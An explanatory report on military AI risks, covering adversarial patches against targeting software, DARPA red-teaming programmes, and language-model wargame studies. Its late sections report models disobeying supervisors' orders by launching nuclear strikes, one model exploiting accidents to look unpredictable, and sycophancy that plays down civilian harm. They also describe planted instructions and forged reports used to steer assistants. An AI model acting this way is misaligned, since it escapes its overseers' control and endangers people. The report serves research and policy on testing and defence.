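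The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also states, on its *SABER* programme page, that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The absence of public cases is weak reassurance, since an army that had fooled an enemy's software would have good reason to keep it secret.

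The threat also depends on how close the system comes to its target. If a surveillance drone flies high with a modest camera, its images will be too blurred for a patch to work. A small attack drone passes through the heights at which patches worked best just before it strikes, often without a radio link to an operator who could correct it. In that case a patch would most probably protect the vehicle underneath, as intended.

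### Defences and their limits

Engineers can defend a model by attacking it during training, adding the altered pictures to the training data with the correct labels, and repeating this as the model changes. In the linear example, this reduces the weights on pixels that are weak evidence of a tank, so small changes add up to less. But some of those weights helped the model on normal pictures, which is one reason CSET warned that robustness tends to reduce performance. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a patch. Woo and Lee recommend training with patches in realistic positions on and around vehicles.

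Other methods give a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. In the linear model, the absolute weights add up to 100, so changing every pixel by at most ε moves the score by at most 100ε. The photograph that scored 0.6 is therefore safe against any change smaller than 0.006 per pixel, and the attack with 0.01 succeeds because it exceeds that limit. For neural networks, such limits are harder to calculate and often small. This kind of guarantee also does not cover a patch that changes a few pixels by 0.5. Separate methods give guarantees for patches up to a certain size. Shrestha and colleagues mention these methods but did not test any. All of these guarantees ensure only that the answer stays the same, so they can hold even when the answer is wrong, for example when the model already mistakes a bus for a tank.

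Comparing different kinds of sensor can help because a printed sheet that fools a camera is unlikely to fool a radar. The benefit depends on how independent the sensors are, as with missile warning. An attacker could combine a printed patch with something that changes the vehicle's heat or radar echo. When bidders asked whether fooling a single sensor would be enough in its tests, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the testers must consider effects on several. The vehicles involved carry cameras paired with laser scanners or thermal sensors.

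Software can also check for unusual inputs, such as a patch of unnatural texture or a lorry that vanishes from one video frame and returns in the next. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable patches may escape some of these monitors because the patches contain less of the fine detail that the monitors detect, but the team has not tested this. Finding a patch does not always enable the AI to recognise the object it was hiding, according to a 2025 comparison of defences that Woo and Lee cite.

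War produces many unusual images that nobody has manipulated, and a monitor can mistake these for attacks. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 images a day, ten of which somebody has manipulated. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, analysts receive about 1,000 false warnings along with the nine real ones, and they may soon stop reading the warnings. Monitoring is still the defence closest to governability. It works better when a warning leads to a response that takes little effort, such as a second look from another angle, than when it grounds a whole fleet of drones.

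### GARD and SABER

DARPA started its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against a wide range of attacks. DARPA (2019) announced it with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. According to DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers lacked a full theory of why the models were vulnerable.

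GARD's public results are mainly tools. One is Armory, a virtual test site where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and change the scenario. It relies on a software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The library covers poisoning, altered inputs, and attempts to steal a model or extract information about its training data (DARPA, 2021). The programme also released a set of sample defences and a collection of photographs of real patches, which lets researchers compare defences on the same material.

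The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the year the programme was due to end. In March 2024 a DARPA official, Matt Turek, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of them to the department's AI office. That is a modest claim, because DARPA itself had called existing defences brittle. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his description of a sticker that could make software mistake a tank for a school bus. Neither his remarks nor the programme page gives a success rate against attacks on a military system.

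GARD's successor in this field, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on finding out how vulnerable military systems are. It is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links, the training process or the model's surroundings.

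The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on four exercises against ground vehicles, then repeats the work with drones and writes up its methods. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the programme, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by late October 2026.

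SABER could fill a gap in the American "reliable" principle, which requires testing within a system's defined uses but not simulated enemy attacks. NATO's promise to protect AI from manipulation comes closer to requiring them. However, SABER's exercises cover only vehicles and aircraft that steer themselves, so they exclude tools like Maven, which finds objects in imagery for analysts. The exercises also last nine months, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models.

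### Seeing a target that is not there

To make Arland's forces fire by mistake, an attacker would normally have to make their software report a threat that does not exist. The camera experiments instead hid vehicles from the software. Shrestha and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that was meant to make the model mislabel every pixel. It hid no vehicles, but it raised the share of background that the model took for a vehicle from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers were not trying to create false vehicles, so an attack designed for that might create more. The radar attack could in principle make the software label a lorry as a rocket launcher, because it changes the label of an object that the software has already found.

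One objection is that attackers want to hide. Lemeire and colleagues themselves write that such attacks appeal because they are stealthy and tend not to lead to physical conflict. In a crisis, Belmark gains nothing by making its own lorries look like rocket launchers, since Arland might shoot at them. During a war it might do so to make Arland waste missiles, but a false target would then widen the war only if it stood somewhere that both sides had so far spared.

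The objection is strong against deliberate false targets, but hiding real targets can still lead indirectly to unintended engagements. Suppose Belmark puts patterns on its tanks that make Arland's software label them as buses. Arland finds out and orders its drone crews to treat buses near the border as possible tanks. A crew may then strike a bus full of passengers. Belmark wanted only to protect its tanks, but its trick would have made that unintended engagement more likely.

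Concealment can also alarm an opponent who discovers it. If Arland's analysts find that a Belmark tank brigade has been invisible to their software for a month, they will ask what it was preparing for. Belmark may have hidden the brigade because it feared an attack, but to Arland this looks the same as preparing one. Robust recognition software would have shown the brigade from the start, when its presence might have seemed routine.

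### Provocation by a third party

The objection about hiding has much less force when the attacker is a state or armed group that wants two other countries to fight. Unlike someone hiding a tank, that attacker wants the false threat to be seen and only its own role to stay hidden.

Suppose such a group makes Arland's drone software falsely report rocket launchers on Belmark's side of the river. The group would intend any escalation that followed, but the escalation would still be inadvertent if an Arland officer ordered the strike and accidental if the drone fired by itself. Arland's military investigators might find only a recognition error, and Belmark would have little reason to believe that an unidentified third party was responsible.

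*Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a RAND study commissioned by the British Foreign Office and published in September 2026, warns that software that fails easily by itself makes an attack easier to hide, because investigators find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. As the techniques spread, non-state groups can also use them, which adds to the list of suspects. RAND based these conclusions on an analysis of five scenarios, so they describe what could happen but not how often it would.

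The plan has serious practical weaknesses, though. The group would need to know a good deal about Arland's software, and its trick would have to get past the officers and any second sensor. The group could try several times, but each attempt might expose it. If every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of provoking a strike and a 5 per cent chance of exposing the group, it would have about a one-in-six chance of provoking a strike before being exposed. If it were exposed, Arland and Belmark might turn on it together.

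A group that can reach the border could also fire a real rocket. Sensors would detect the explosion and officers would believe it was real, and the attacker would need no knowledge of neural networks. Deceiving the software makes sense mainly for an attacker who has no such weapon, or where a machine responds before a person can check. Requiring independent confirmation before any use of force would remove most of the opportunity for deception in both cases. It would probably also have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship much earlier.

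### Acting early after a discovered compromise

If Arland's leaders learn that someone has tampered with their air defences, whether they strike first depends on what they stand to lose by waiting.

To illustrate the pressure to strike first with rough numbers, suppose Arland's leaders rate the harm from starting a war at 60 on an arbitrary scale. They rate the harm from being attacked first at 40 if their air defences work and 100 if the defences fail. Waiting does no harm if Belmark never attacks. They would strike first only if the expected harm from waiting were higher than 60.

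| Condition of Arland's air defences | Cost of being attacked first | Striking first looks cheaper if the chance of a Belmark attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 40 | Never |
| Compromised for certain | 100 | 60% |
| Equal chance of working and failing | 70 | 86% |
| Compromised, with a separate backup | 50 | Never |

With working defences, Arland prefers to wait even if it is sure that Belmark will attack. After Arland discovers the tampering, a 61 per cent chance of attack is enough to make a first strike look better than waiting. The discovery may also raise Arland's estimate of that chance, because tampering with air defences looks like preparation for a raid. A backup that does not use the compromised software restores Arland's original preference for waiting.

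The attacker's wish to hide does not prevent escalation here, and may make it worse. Belmark might have entered the system only to spy, or to have an option for a war it hoped to avoid. Because it kept the operation secret, it cannot easily explain its purpose once Arland finds the traces. Arland might also blame Belmark for a third country's actions or an ordinary fault. RAND lists such mistaken attribution as a possible source of miscalculation, and adds that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first.

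Such a drastic reaction is unlikely outside a severe crisis, partly because Arland has options between waiting and war that the table leaves out, such as repairing the software, dispersing aircraft or calling Belmark. A compromised system can also make leaders more cautious, because Arland's generals have less reason to trust a plan for a first strike if it relies on recognition software that may be faulty. The pressure to strike first is greatest when the compromised system is defensive and the offensive forces still work.

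Governments also tend to judge an incident by the damage it does. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews and scenario exercises, concludes that effects on the ground will continue to drive escalation, whether or not a system uses AI. Tampering that has destroyed nothing would then count as espionage, which states usually answer without force. The report also finds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception. Both findings can be true, because leaders may react mildly to tampering in calm periods but misread it when they already expect an attack.

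RAND advises governments to prepare recovery plans and fallback options for AI-enabled military systems, including those that support nuclear command. Arland would need its fallback in place before anyone discovered the tampering. Engineers who find the tampering during a crisis may need days to find out how far it extends, and a backup hastily copied from the same software could contain the same fault.

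## Language models in simulated crises

Arland's commanders can use image-recognition software to detect a rocket launcher and a large language model to advise them on how to respond. Since 2024, researchers have had such models play national leaders in invented crises and recorded their choices. Many of the models escalated, some as far as nuclear strikes, and many gave different answers when researchers repeated a question. This happened without any tampering or software malfunction. A commander who followed such advice without expecting the adversary to react strongly could cause inadvertent escalation. A requirement that AI work as intended might not prevent this, because nobody had specified how much escalation the models should recommend.

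### The first experiments

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in a simulated world of eight invented nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design. In each simulation one model played all eight nations, which had their own histories and aims. A simulation lasted 14 simulated days and started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every day the nations chose from 27 actions, and a language model worked out the consequences. The researchers ran each simulation ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

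All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. According to a brief on the experiment from Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, the most aggressive and least predictable model was the only one that had not undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training rewards a model for giving the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear choices were rare outliers. Because one nuclear strike cancels out thirty peace initiatives in the scoring, a few outliers can sharply raise the average score. The outliers still matter, since one nuclear strike would be enough to transform a real crisis.

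Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than a hundred national-security experts and to language models. Nuclear weapons were not among the options. The two groups agreed on a good deal, but Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. In a smaller exercise, reported in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human team kept escalating against China, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The larger study deserves more weight, but the smaller one is a reason not to assume that people are always more cautious than models.

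*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) studied the consistency of language models' decisions and found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed them.

### The King's College London nuclear games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw verbal descriptions of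 them without the scores Payne used in his analysis.

The result that attracted most attention was that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The Common Dreams headline *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* makes this sound like a share of decisions rather than games. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. By coincidence, both sides also made such signals in 95 per cent of games. About three quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.

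Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only one of these was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. One case in 21 games is too few to estimate a rate. If the games were independent samples, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 24 per cent.

The models also never chose any of the eight options that were concessions of some kind, even when they were losing. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level.

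### Deadlines and assigned roles

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of cases. With a deadline, it won six out of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A difference in victories this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, but the difference in nuclear use is much harder to explain by chance. Testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would therefore have made it look far more restrained than it was with one.

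The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The scenarios also pushed the models towards force in other ways. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as its reason for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Every game also ended with a winner, which a real crisis may not. A model told to play an unpredictable leader in a game it could win was partly following its instructions when it gambled.

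In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players acted for two nuclear-armed nations with a long-standing border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis until the researchers gave one side an explicit objective. This suggests that some of the escalation in such games comes from the goals that people write into them, though the result is preliminary because each version was run only a few times. The danger would still be real, because military staffs also give their software objectives and deadlines, such as "secure the eastern bank by Friday".

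### Accidents inside the games

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an unauthorised act. The program reported the accident only to the side that suffered it. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the program raised each choice to the maximum. In both games, GPT-5.2 had already escalated deliberately to a high level. An accident that turns a border patrol into a skirmish leaves room to recover, but one that follows a final nuclear warning may leave none. Advice that takes a conflict to a high level therefore makes later malfunctions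 more dangerous, even if they become no more frequent.

The opponents could not tell accidents from intended moves, much as Belmark could not tell why Arland's missile had been fired. Some models exploited this confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it unpredictable and that this could be useful. A government that used a real malfunction this way would find it harder to convince others that its next malfunction was an accident.

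### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country made the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in all. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

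The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent. These rates are much lower than the headline figure from Payne's games, partly because they count single answers, whereas a game with dozens of decisions offers many chances to cross a threshold at least once.

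All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. If a model gave its most common answer 84.5 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match on about 43 per cent of prompts (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43), and at least four would match on about 83 per cent. In the tests, at least four matched on only 67 per cent, so the disagreement must be unevenly spread. The models answer some prompts consistently, while their answers to others are nearly evenly split. An officer who sees only one answer cannot tell whether the model would give it consistently.

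Some of the disagreement may come from the format, because the researchers shuffled the options before each run and language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. The inconsistency is still a fault, since the order of a list should not affect advice about nuclear weapons.

The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reported a different pattern on an earlier CSIS benchmark that covered foreign policy more broadly, where eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The two results are compatible because the earlier benchmark did not focus on nuclear decisions. Different advice can also be sensible because countries' situations differ,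 and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design whether it was.

### How fifty words changed the results

Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment to see whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They used only the neutral starting situation and one small model, Mistral-7B, which had received less safety training than most commercial models. They ran ten simulations for each change they tried.

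The first change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the temperature T determines how strongly it prefers the higher scores:

probability of option i = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ the sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all options

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model chooses between whole actions and scores negotiation 2, mobilisation 1 and a strike 0.

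| Temperature | Negotiate | Mobilise | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a high sampling temperature, a language model sometimes picks an action to which it assigned a low probability, including a strike. In one experiment, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.96. Reducing it to 0.01 cut the score by 48 per cent.

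The second change added a short text to the roughly 1,800-word instructions. A summary of research on escalation reduced the score by 8 per cent. Asking the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced it by 28 per cent, and asking it to think about de-escalation reduced it by 57 per cent. With the de-escalation text, nuclear actions fell from about six across ten simulations to none.

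Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that the earlier findings describe models at particular settings, without instructions to be careful, and that a tendency to escalate is not a fixed trait. However, the interventions slowed the escalation without stopping it. Under the de-escalation prompt, the average score was 2.76 over the whole game but had reached 6.5 by the last day. The researchers did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and they acknowledge that other models may respond differently.

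A model with a low escalation score can still give bad advice. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents came to predict that GPT-5.2 would not respond forcefully, and they exploited this. An adviser that always recommends restraint could therefore make an attack more likely.

### Why a consistent model can still escalate

People often call a model unreliable when it favours force, gives different answers to the same question or can be tricked, but these are separate problems. The table shows how often four imaginary models might recommend a strike if officers asked each one the same question 100 times under three conditions.

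| Model | Original question | Harmless rewording | False report added by an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalatory | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inconsistent | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Open to manipulation | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The escalatory model is perfectly consistent. Lowering the temperature would not make it more cautious, because doing so only strengthens a model's existing preferences. If the scores for negotiation and a strike in the earlier example were swapped, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.01 would raise the chance of a strike from 67 to 100 per cent. Elbaum and Panter's model escalated less at low temperatures, presumably because its preferred actions were milder than the ones it picked at random.

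A reliability requirement covers inconsistency most clearly. An officer who gets a different recommendation after changing a few words cannot depend on either. Testers can detect this problem by repeating and rewording questions.

The same requirement covers a leaning towards escalation only if somebody has defined what the system should recommend. The American principle requires "explicit, well-defined uses", but "suggest courses of action" does not specify how forceful those actions should be. Engineers can check whether software has correctly labelled a picture of a tank, but Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers against which to grade their models. A ministry would have to write its own standard, for example that the software must always include an option that avoids force and must state how the opponent might misread each of the other options. Testing would then reveal whether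 a model consistently breaks that standard.

Resistance to manipulation needs a separate test, because the fourth model in the table would pass any test that contained no deceptive documents. NATO's wording covers this case more clearly than the American wording does.

### Planted instructions and false documents

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it analyses as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can insert a sentence into one of those documents can therefore try to give the model instructions. Security researchers have repeatedly steered commercial assistants this way, using text in web pages and e-mails. Like the printed patches that fool image software, the technique does not require breaking into the system.

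A false document makes a false claim, for example that Belmark has begun to fuel its missiles, without giving any orders. Software could in principle strip out text that looks like a command, but it could not filter out a forged report, which looks like any other report. The only remedy is to check the report's source. Human analysts fall for forgeries too, but a model may repeat the claim in a summary that no longer shows where it came from, as happened with the false finding about the Chinese ship.

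The crisis experiments show how much a few sentences can influence a model, although they did not test hostile text. Three of the eight models tested by Jensen and colleagues recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Claude used one line of Payne's scenario to justify a nuclear threat. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, fewer than 50 words cut escalation by more than half, and other words could probably increase it. The researchers wrote all of these sentences openly into the instructions or the scenario. A planted sentence would have to compete with honest text and would probably be less effective.

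False information can also enter by accident. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical military exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" is lost along the way, and the officer at the end sees three documents that agree because they are all based on the same fictional strike. The article recommends marking exercise material in a way that survives copying, and injecting faults to test whether the marking holds. Both measures would also help against enemy forgeries, although an enemy would try to imitate the marks of a genuine report.

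The Atlantic Council warns that once NATO depends on AI decision support, interference with its data and models could impair the alliance's ability to see, decide and act. Widespread use of the same model would add to this risk. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that shared models reduce the variety of judgement a command relies on to notice what any one model misses. A text that deceives one headquarters might then deceive its neighbours.

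### From a game to a commander's staff

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists. According to Axios, the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid targeting Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

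Most of the experiments had language models make the final decision, as a president would, which is a role that armed forces have not given them. A model on a military staff drafts options that officers can reject. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargames between language models provide data about the models and not about the human behaviour behind real conflicts. This is a strong objection to using the games to forecast wars, but a weaker one to using them to evaluate military AI, because a commander needs to know the models' own tendencies. The games still leave out the person who reads the advice.

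How officers would respond to such advice is the least certain part, and behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is scarce. Officers might dismiss a recommendation to use nuclear weapons as absurd but accept a slightly too forceful naval patrol without question, so moderate errors could pass the human check more easily than extreme ones. A model can also influence a decision without recommending anything, for instance if four of the five options it drafts involve force. Common Dreams reported that Tong Zhao of Princeton University told New Scientist that planners may have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 became most aggressive under time pressure.

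Other weaknesses may matter more in daily staff work than a tendency to escalate. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists sycophancy separately from escalation risk. A sycophantic system tells its users what they want to hear, for example by playing down estimates of civilian harm. It would be as escalatory as the officer using it, and a test with neutral questions might miss the problem. In an experiment with staff officers at the US Army War College, language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember information over long periods, Military Strategy Magazine reports. A plan that puts a ship on the wrong side of a maritime boundary could start a clash even if the model that wrote it had no tendency to escalate.

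### Whether the results hold for newer models

Developers have since replaced the models that Rivera and colleagues tested, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including some built to reason step by step before answering. In those simulations, some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, which is a failure of governability as well as of judgement. The 2026 studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues tested still newer models and again found frequent nuclear threats. Because escalation has appeared in several generations of models, it would be unwise to assume that the latest ones are free of it.

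It is much harder to estimate the size of the problem in other models from these studies. Each study used its own scenarios, options and scores, so their results can't be used to identify a trend. Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences in escalation between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models, and a model that gave forceful answers to one kind of nuclear question often gave mild answers to another. A version adapted for military use might differ again, because its instructions and training would differ from the public product's. A good score for one model is also weak evidence of how its successor would behave.

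This makes repeated testing more useful than any single result. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts, so others can use them to test new models. The full set requires 47,570 answers from each model, which a computer could collect well within the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. But developers may train future models on the published questions, deliberately or not, so a defence ministry would also need a private set of scenarios, including some with deadlines, some with explicit objectives and some with forged reports among the documents.

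## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and what testing can prove

The US Defense Department has a written standard for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, though there is no agreed standard for how forceful a language model's advice to a commander should be. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. The official who presented the revision called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive sets conditions for developing and fielding autonomous weapons, and many of those conditions depend on tests.

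### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It does not mention escalation, but an unintended engagement turns a machine's error into an attack on somebody, so preventing one also removes a possible cause of escalation.

The directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality. Its list of causes includes coding errors, human error and poor communications, as well as jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a drone that attacked a bus by saying that an enemy deceived it or that nobody expected a bus there. This definition goes further than the "reliable" principle of 2020, which requires testing only within a system's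 defined uses. The wording predates the current interest in AI; the Federation of American Scientists quoted much the same list from the 2012 version.

The glossary sets the aim of reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than eliminating them, since a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which suggests that the department did not yet have them in 2023.

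Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods after seeing how the weapon behaves. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, check that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data, and retest the weapon after changes. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off and a display that shows the system's status.

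The directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons. An official told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber weapons. An unarmed drone boat that speeds towards a foreign patrol vessel is therefore outside the rule, although it could start a clash. Software that only advises a person is also outside the rule. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

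### Limits of time and area

An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get the operator's input before continuing.

Suppose Arland sends a drone to hunt for rocket launchers in a square five kilometres wide, on its own side of the river, for 20 minutes. If the drone finds nothing in that time, it must break off or ask for new instructions. If jamming has cut the radio link, it must break off. The drone may still hit the wrong vehicle, but it should not hit anything in Belmark, or anything at all once a ceasefire begins an hour later. The clause requiring this may be the directive's most useful one for preventing escalation, because limits on where and when a weapon can attack help even if nobody knows the weapon's error rate.

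The limits can fail if an opponent gives the drone a false position. A false satellite-navigation signal that shifts the drone's calculated position by three kilometres could move part of its search area across the river. Commanders may also set very wide limits, especially when jamming is likely, because a drone that breaks off is wasted. The requirement to stop or ask also does not cover errors that the drone does not detect. If, after five minutes and inside the square, it wrongly identifies a bus as a rocket launcher with high confidence, it will attack because it is still within its limits.

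### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Before anyone fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. These three officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures requires a new review.

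Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend drones in a similar way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

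The defensive exemptions account for salvos that arrive too fast for people to approve each shot, but whether a weapon qualifies depends on what the armed forces intend it to attack. A Patriot battery in automatic mode that guarded an air base against missiles would probably qualify, even though Patriot crews killed three airmen in 2003 after mistaking their aircraft for missiles. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests.

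The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver is easy to defend when troops need a weapon quickly, but that need is most likely to arise in a crisis, when an unintended engagement would also be most dangerous.

The public does not know whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). In 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The reviews may have been secret, or no weapon may have needed one because the exemptions covered most of what the armed forces used.

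### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction p of its uses and testers run n trials. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became very unlikely, usually taken to mean a probability of 5 per cent:

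(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut for calculating it the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests do not show that it is.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Duration at ten trials a day |
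|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

An upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate is not very reassuring in a large war. If autonomous weapons carried out 1,000 attacks a day, roughly the American pace at the start of the war with Iran, and failed once in 100 uses, about ten attacks a day would go wrong. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure would be roughly one in ten each day and about even over a week.

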